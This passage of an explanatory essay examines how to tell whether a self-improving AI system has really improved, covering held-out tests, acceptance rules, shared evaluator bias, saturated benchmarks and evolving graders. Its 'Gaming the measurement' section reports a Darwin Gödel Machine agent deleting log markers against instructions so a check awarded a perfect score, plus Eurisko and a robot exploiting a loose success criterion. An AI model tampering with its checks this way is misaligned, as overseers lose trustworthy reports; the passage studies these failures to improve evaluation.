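| Research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3.4 |
| Weather model | 0.262 | 0.793 | 2.6 |

The last figure is rough because it comes from three runs per agent on one task. But all four differences are in the same direction, and luck in the selection can't explain any of them. These tests cover only agents from the main run, so the six rewrites accepted in the other two runs have no comparable evidence behind them.

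In other loops, much of the gain can be limited to the tasks used for selection. Chen and colleagues describe the Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent whose score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to evolve it, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so luck need not explain the whole gap, but quoting only the first result would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

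### Reusing the same tasks safely

The null model assumes that proposals are independent of the test, but in a real loop the improver receives earlier versions' scores and can fit its next proposals to those tasks. Using new tasks in every round would prevent this, but they are expensive.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE that lets a loop keep the same tasks:

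1. Run the current system and up to *K* candidates on the same tasks.
2. For each candidate, count the tasks on which only one of the two systems succeeds. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of them, so calculate how often a fair coin would give it as many wins.
3. Accept a candidate only if that probability is below a threshold, which falls as the run goes on. If several pass, take the one with the largest gain.
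4. Tell the improver which candidate won, if any, and nothing about the scores.

Because of step 4, the improver's proposals can depend on the test only through the list of past decisions. The number of possible lists is finite, so the rule can divide its total allowance for error among them. Suppose the allowance is 5%, there are eight candidates per round, and half of each share goes to a separate estimate of the size of the gain. The threshold in the first round is about 0.0008. A candidate that wins 30 tasks and loses 10 fails because its probability, 0.0011, is above the threshold, while one that wins 31 and loses 9 passes. By round 100, after three acceptances, about 80 million lists are possible, and the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

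This makes late improvements hard to detect. With 2,000 tasks and two systems that differ on 10% of them, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 points in the first round to about 6 points in round 100.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts types of forest cover. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and each method had 30 runs. The team called an accepted change false if it brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The results below are for a selection test of 2,000 examples.

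| Acceptance rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 (19%) | 7.04 points |
| Population search | 14.3 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Archive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 (18%) | 3.89 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 (2%) | 6.45 points |
| 5% split equally over all tests in the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
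| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero, but it didn't produce a better program than the simplest rule, "highest score wins". That rule made 75 false acceptances and ended with the same gain, which its own test overstated by only 0.43 points. False acceptances did little harm here, but they matter more when someone needs to know which changes helped or when a bad change could do serious damage.

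An ordinary significance test removed most of the errors, and with 10,000 examples it had the highest final gain of any method (7.23 points) and three false acceptances. REUSE adds a guarantee, but the guarantee requires many tasks. On a benchmark with 60 tasks, a candidate in the first round would have to gain at least 11 tasks and lose none. Many coding agents select on benchmarks of about that size, so a larger test may help them more than a better rule.

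### When the second evaluator has the same weakness

More tasks can't correct an evaluator that consistently makes the same mistake. Chen and colleagues express the effect on a separate test, or audit, as

expected measured gain = expected true gain + λ × expected growth in the evaluator's bias

Here the bias is how much the evaluator inside the loop overrates a system, and λ is the share of that bias that the audit's evaluator also has. Suppose a loop improves answers by 2 points but also makes them sound more authoritative, which leads the loop's evaluator to overrate them by an extra 10 points. An audit with λ = 0.6 will report a gain of 8 points, and an audit with λ = 0 will report a gain of 2.

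*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this in a language model that wrote several answers to grade-school maths problems, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own preferences. Zhou kept the correct answers for a hidden check. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

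Judges from other companies' model families accepted many of the same errors. The table covers the run in which the effect was smallest.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger model of the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

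Requiring three judges to agree didn't help much. When Zhou used the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This suggests that the inflation came from using the judge's approval as the reward rather than from the training method.

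When asked to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one given, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, but seeing a plausible answer led it to accept wrong ones.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test with a weaker judge, having the judge commit to an answer first made the inflation slightly worse. The original effect also depends on the model giving many wrong answers. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the model was right 84% of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points after training.

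A system's own evaluator can also influence a panel that is supposed to be independent. Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves its graders along with its agents. Its evolved proof-writer beat a human-engineered one when the panel included a grader the system had evolved. Chen and colleagues report that, without that grader, the evolved proof-writer scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one 4.08.

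### Gaming the measurement

An early case of gaming occurred in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which gave each of its rules of thumb a number for its worth and relied more on those with high numbers. One rule that Eurisko had written soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards offered little protection because Eurisko's rules could change the code containing those safeguards, so Lenat eventually put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't modify it.

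The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar about four decades later. Its developers wrote a check to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests. The check looked for certain markers in the agent's records. One agent removed the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The check then found no false claims and gave the agent a perfect score, but the underlying problem remained.

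A system can also exploit a poorly defined criterion without tampering with the evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-learning loop that counted a reaching movement as successful if it ended within a sphere around the target. The robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The loop accepted new skills that had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, but over 123 rounds the robot never completed the job it was meant to learn.

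None of these cases requires an intention to deceive. Eurisko's rule could spread because the program favoured whatever had a high number. Keeping the scoring code out of the system's reach would have prevented the first two cases but not the third, where someone had to watch the robot or check whether it completed the whole job.

### Practice on IQ tests

People's scores also rise when they take the same kind of test repeatedly. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) pooled 50 studies of cognitive ability tests and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when people had coaching or took the identical test again. Part of the gain probably comes from knowing what the questions look like and how to divide one's time, which are real but narrow skills.

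Training shows the same pattern more clearly. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) reviewed studies of exercises that require people to hold information in mind. Trained people got better at similar memory tasks, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when compared with groups that had also done some activity.

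The comparison group is essential because people who take a test twice improve even without training. A self-improving system needs a similar control. Researchers can run the same loop with its scores shuffled among the proposals, or with proposals that can't help, and measure the gain that still appears.

### How often researchers check

The survey by Chen and colleagues records how many of its 90 self-improvement studies used each safeguard.

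| Safeguard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 (60%) |
| Separate test of two or more reruns of the whole loop | 20 (22%) |
| Control such as shuffled feedback | 17 (19%) |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 (19%) |

The first two figures are probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a human independently classified a random sample. A third reader settled 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174. Among the 22 studies of this kind in the sample, 45% used untouched tasks and 14% checked reruns. The survey counts controls such as shuffled feedback but doesn't measure how much false gain they revealed, so their practical effect is still unclear.

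The missing reruns are a serious gap, because one successful run can't show that a loop works reliably. Chen and colleagues mention the system Athanor, whose developers retested their 23 best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Another team, working on detecting faked medical images, found that its best single-run result often failed to repeat.

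This is partly because rerunning a loop may mean training many models again. Reporting the selection score and the held-out score side by side takes much less work, but 64 of the 90 studies did not report them in a way that would reveal a disagreement. In one study of heart-trace analysis that did, errors on the examples that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. But the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when results on three of the benchmarks got worse.

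### What would settle a particular case

To find out whether a given gain is real, an examiner would:

1. freeze the old and new versions before opening the test;
2. run both on the same new tasks, with equal resources and enough tasks to detect the claimed gain;
3. score them with an evaluator whose errors are unrelated to those of the evaluator in the loop, such as a program that checks the answers;
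4. keep the scoring code out of the system's reach and inspect a sample of the successes.

If the gain persists, the new version is better at that kind of task. To learn whether the loop reliably produces such gains, the examiner also has to rerun the whole loop several times and test every final version, including those from disappointing runs. If a loop were as likely to do harm as good, the chance of five reruns all showing a gain would be 1 in 32.

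## What happens when a system outgrows its test

Even a test that nobody has gamed stops being useful once systems get nearly everything right. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level academic questions, in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The exam's makers also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already measured 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

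SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin and Huxley machines used to choose their changes, lost its value in another way. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. On such a benchmark, a system may gain the last few points by memorizing what the tests accept rather than by programming better.

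With the formula behind Epoch AI's index, one can calculate how much power a test loses as scores approach 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a new version of a system is 5 points more capable than the old one. If the old version scores 50%, the new one should score 62%, and each version must answer about 130 questions for that gap to be twice its standard error. That number rises to about 900 if the old version scores 95%, because the new one should then score only 97%.

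When a test inside a learning loop leaves no room for higher scores, the search for improvements also stops. In one experiment, a program learned to write scientific papers that a fixed automated reviewer would accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the program, although human reviewers had accepted only half of the real papers in the same data set. After that, a better writer would score no higher, so the loop had no way to select it. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the same stall in long runs, where every candidate eventually looked about the same.

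A test that every agent passes can't guide further improvement. Iacob argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a test limits how far a self-improving agent can improve. This is a little too strong. The agents that AIDE² evolved also got better at tasks outside the selection set, so what a system learns from a test can carry over to other tasks.

A score can stall even when the test is sound. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. He also points out that some problems have a ceiling. Computers have solved checkers, so no amount of intelligence can improve on the best play. An examiner can check whether the test is at fault by giving the last few candidates a harder one. If their scores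 differ, the old test was the obstacle.

But someone has to write and mark that harder test, and in 2015 Yampolskiy considered testing for intelligence above the tester's own level an unsolved problem.

### Letting the evaluator improve too

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose graders evolve along with its agents, takes its name from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that species must keep adapting to one another merely to hold their place. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a loop that works like this:

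1. Freeze the current evaluator, so that it scores every agent by the same standard until the next checkpoint.
2. Edit and test agents, choosing parents by their descendants' results, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. The edits can also change the evaluator's code, which produces challengers.
3. At the checkpoint, score the evaluator and its challengers on the "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. Replace the evaluator only if a challenger does better.
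4. After a replacement, erase every score that depended on the old evaluator.
5. Run twice as many evaluations before the next checkpoint as before the last one.

For paper writing, the anchor is a set of real papers with the accept or reject decisions people made on them. No data set contains the correct paper for a given title, so the system uses these decisions to improve the judge, then uses the judge to improve the writer.

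Step 3 compares evaluators cautiously, using a low estimate of each one's accuracy (the 5th percentile of a probability distribution). An evaluator that gets 75 of 100 examples right has an estimate of 0.67 and beats one that gets 8 of 10 right, which has an estimate of 0.53, because a lucky streak is much less likely over 100 examples.

The system had to erase the old scores. In a control run that kept them, the agents' rankings before and after each replacement correlated at 0.90 or more, so the new evaluator hardly affected the search. Erasing scores means that some agents need scoring again, so the checkpoints get further apart to limit the extra work. With 12,288 evaluations and checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the system redoes at most 16,383 scores, compared with about 75 million if it redid every earlier score after each evaluation.

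The October 2026 version of the paper compares this system with one that searches the same way but keeps its evaluator fixed. The table lists the best agent from each.

| Task and measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | none |
| Olympiad proofs, mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.07 |
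| Olympiad proofs, full credit | 45.0% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| DeepSWE, 28 held-out coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | none |
| Polyglot, 166 held-out coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | none |

The paper-writing result is the strongest. The best writer took five times as much search as the baseline's writer, but another reached 38.8% with about the same amount of search as the baseline's. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself. Without that reviewer, the best writer still scores 43.7%, compared with 25.7% for the baseline's. But all four reviewers are language models, so they may share errors that a human reviewer would catch.

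The hand-built system still produced more full-credit proofs than the evolved prover, which made up for this with more nearly complete proofs. The evolved prover beat the baseline in full-credit proofs only with the grader that evolved with it, which gave full credit to 12 of its 20 proofs. The other two graders gave full credit to 8 and 9. All three gave full credit to 9 of the baseline's proofs. With only 20 problems, any of these gaps could be due to chance.

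The coding gains were two extra tasks on DeepSWE and three on Polyglot. On Polyglot the search also used between 1.35 and 1.72 times fewer tokens, because asking a reviewer about a patch takes far fewer tokens than having an agent work through a task. A better reviewer probably did not produce the DeepSWE gain. The best coder appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, and every reviewer before the last one accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last reviewer was the first to separate good patches from bad ones, but it still rejected 65% of the patches that passed.

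Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits what their evaluators can learn. The evaluators will learn any errors it contains, so a reviewer that was perfect by this standard would agree with every past decision, including the mistaken ones. Even if the anchor is good, they can learn only the distinctions it already makes. The paper quantifies this limit by showing that, when the system compares evaluators on the whole anchor, each replacement has to get at least one more example right than the evaluator it replaces. An anchor of 100 examples therefore allows at most 100 replacements.

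A loop can also keep its scoring method and make the tasks harder. In another experiment, agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the researchers put progressively wider obstacles in its path. They then asked the agents to design rewards for jumping, a task not used in the search. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without. These are too few runs to show much, and the method relied on people who knew how to make walking harder.

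### A metric from ten examples

Many users don't have a hundred judged papers to use as an anchor. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from ten reference items. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds a metric from small detectors, each detecting one kind of flaw, and evolves the combination until the metric agrees with the references.

Ten examples alone can't identify a good metric. If each has a right and a wrong verdict, a metric that guesses at random will get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so a search through 20 such metrics would probably find one. Double Ratchet therefore also uses the consensus on unlabelled outputs and checks the metric against a second reference set kept out of the search. When the researchers removed the safeguards tied to the references, the metric collapsed into an uninformative detector.

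With the safeguards in place, a loop guided by the evolved metric achieved 88 to 110% of the gain that the same loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. For example, if correct answers raised a score from 50 to 60, the evolved metric would raise it to between 58.8 and 61. The tasks were writing programs, querying databases and writing reports.

The method also failed on the report task, where the system learned to game the rubric. Only an independent judge caught this, so the evolved metric still needed an outside check. One detector fixed the problem, and a judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. Nobody can calculate the 88 to 110% figure without a good standard for comparison, and the tasks where an evolved metric would be most useful don't have one.

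### Measuring systems against each other

A contest needs no answer key, and it gets harder as the contestants improve. In Samuel's checkers program, the learning version, Alpha, played against another version, Beta. But beating the current champion isn't always progress, because one player can beat a second, and the second can beat a third, while the third still beats the first.

Suppose each player rolls a three-sided die and the higher number wins:

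| Player | Faces | Average roll | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A |

Each player beats the next with probability 5/9. A loop that starts with A and keeps whoever beats the champion will replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. It will then have recorded three improvements and returned to A, while the average roll stayed at 5.

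Such circles occur in real contests. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash each other. In each round, the model evolved a new program against earlier champions. When a program faced all previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of circles of three fell by 77%. In the dice example, this rule would let C replace A but then reject B, because B loses to A.

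Competing against all the earlier champions keeps a system from cycling through the same strategies, but it doesn't show that the winner is good at anything else. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested their programs against ones that people had written. Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists. Together they beat or drew with 96.3% of 294 human-written programs, but each one alone beat or drew with only 27.9% on average. Evolving over many rounds against changing opponents made the programs better against a fixed set of human-written ones that they had never met, and one of the best beat or drew with about 85% of these.

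A contest in Core War measures skill at Core War. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a contest for any two systems that can hold a conversation, based on Turing's game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. System B talks to a partner that is either another copy of B or system A pretending to be B, with equal chances, and has to guess which it is. A is at least as intelligent as B if

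probability that B guesses right ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance. If B can't imitate A equally well, A is strictly more intelligent. The reasoning is that A must be able to do whatever B can do, as far as B is able to check. Mitropolsky adds that publicity, which spoils most tests, would improve this one, because models would learn to question and imitate each other more skilfully.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,160 of these games played by nine language models. Ranking the models by their average success as imitator and judge gave broadly the same order as the public leaderboards, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and the small model Ministral 8B last. That is a surprisingly good result for a test with no built-in questions. But the average combines two different skills. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, fooling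 the other models 91% of the time, but as a judge it was right only 55% of the time.

The game also rewards familiarity. An agent that asks its partner for a secret password will catch any imitator that doesn't know it, however intelligent. Letting the imitator question a copy of its target beforehand prevents this particular trick. Style matters too, since 88.5% of the games in which the researchers could classify the judge's questions included some about style or identity, and only 7.2% relied on knowledge and reasoning alone. But style isn't the whole explanation, because most of the results they retested didn't change when they forbade questions about it.

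Rankings can be circular here too. Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may fail to imitate C, because A only had to fool B, and C may ask questions that would never occur to B. With no allowance for error, A could imitate C in just under 60% of such chains.

For a self-improving system, the more serious limit is the judge's ability to detect imitation. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude recognised it 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. Ministral 8B hardly ever recognised Gemini, however long they talked. An old version of a system could use this test to check whether its successor has lost an ability that the old version can test for, but it couldn't rank two successors that both pass.

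### Answers that are easier to check than to find

For some tasks, a weaker examiner can grade a stronger system because checking an answer takes much less ability than finding one. Suppose the examiner gives the system a list of 60 large numbers and the total of some that he has secretly picked. The system has to find a set of numbers from the list that adds up to that total. There are more than a billion billion possible sets, but the examiner can check any answer by adding up at most 60 numbers. He can make the puzzle harder just by lengthening the list, so he can set problems that he could never solve himself.

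Mathematical proof is a richer example. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A small program can check each line without information about why the proof works or how anyone found it. A computer could verify the theorem about self-improvement checks in *The Self-Improvement Problem* this way. Formal checking would also have prevented the graders' disagreement over the Red Queen system's olympiad proofs, which were written in ordinary language.

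A computer check still depends on a person to state the theorem. If the formal statement leaves out a condition, a system can prove something trivial and pass. The check also gives no partial credit. Two versions of a system both score zero on problems far beyond them, so the examiner needs problems at many levels of difficulty to compare them.

Checkable tasks leave out a lot of what people mean by intelligence. A proof checker can't show which theorems are worth proving or whether an explanation helps anyone understand them. There is no comparable check for good advice, a fair compromise or a well-chosen research project. Forecasts and long-term plans can eventually be checked against events, but perhaps years after someone had to choose between two versions of the system. Programming is only partly checkable; for example, some SWE-bench tests rejected correct solutions.

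It is also hard to check whether a system has designed a better successor. A proof can establish this only for a successor simple enough to reason about. Otherwise someone has to run the successor on tasks, and must again decide which tasks to use. An examiner who relies on checkable tasks can therefore track a system's progress in mathematics far above his own level and still know very little about its judgement.

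### When a new criterion still measures the same thing

Scores from a new test may not be comparable with scores from the test it replaced. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes the rules that govern a system's behaviour, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criterion that decides which changes to keep. In an ordinary neural network, these are the weights, the training algorithm and the loss. Koch argues that an evaluation can reach a definite verdict only if the criterion stays fixed throughout, although the system may revise the criterion later.

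The Red Queen system follows this principle by freezing its evaluator between checkpoints. Its criterion also changes less than it may seem to, because the reviewer that judges the writer is itself measured against an anchor that never changes. If each new reviewer agrees with more of the same past decisions, it measures the same thing more accurately.

Iacob and colleagues also tried scoring reviewers on more than agreement with the anchor. The baseline's reviewer had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this kind of bias, their system collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This objective made up a quarter of a reviewer's score, and agreement with the anchor made up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at nearly the same rate, about 30%.

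Its agreement with human decisions on held-out papers fell from 84% to 80%. People had accepted half of these 100 papers, so the published rates are enough to work out which kinds of mistakes became more or less common.

| Reviewer | Rejected a paper that people accepted | Accepted a paper that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new objective | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| After | 19 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

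The new reviewer is stricter with all papers. It may have corrected a bias, or it may now measure something different from what people meant by a good paper. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the AI-written ones.

An examiner who replaces a test can compare the new one with the old by running both on systems that the old test could still tell apart. If both tests rank those systems in nearly the same order, the new one probably measures a similar ability. If the order changes a great deal, the new test may be more accurate or may measure something else, and only cases with known answers can show which explanation is right.

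Those cases don't cover the work for which the new test is most needed. Two reviewers can agree with all 100 decisions in an anchor and still disagree about a paper better than any of the 100 already judged. Their records on the anchor are identical, so someone has to find out which reviewer is right another way, such as by repeating the paper's experiment or checking its proof.
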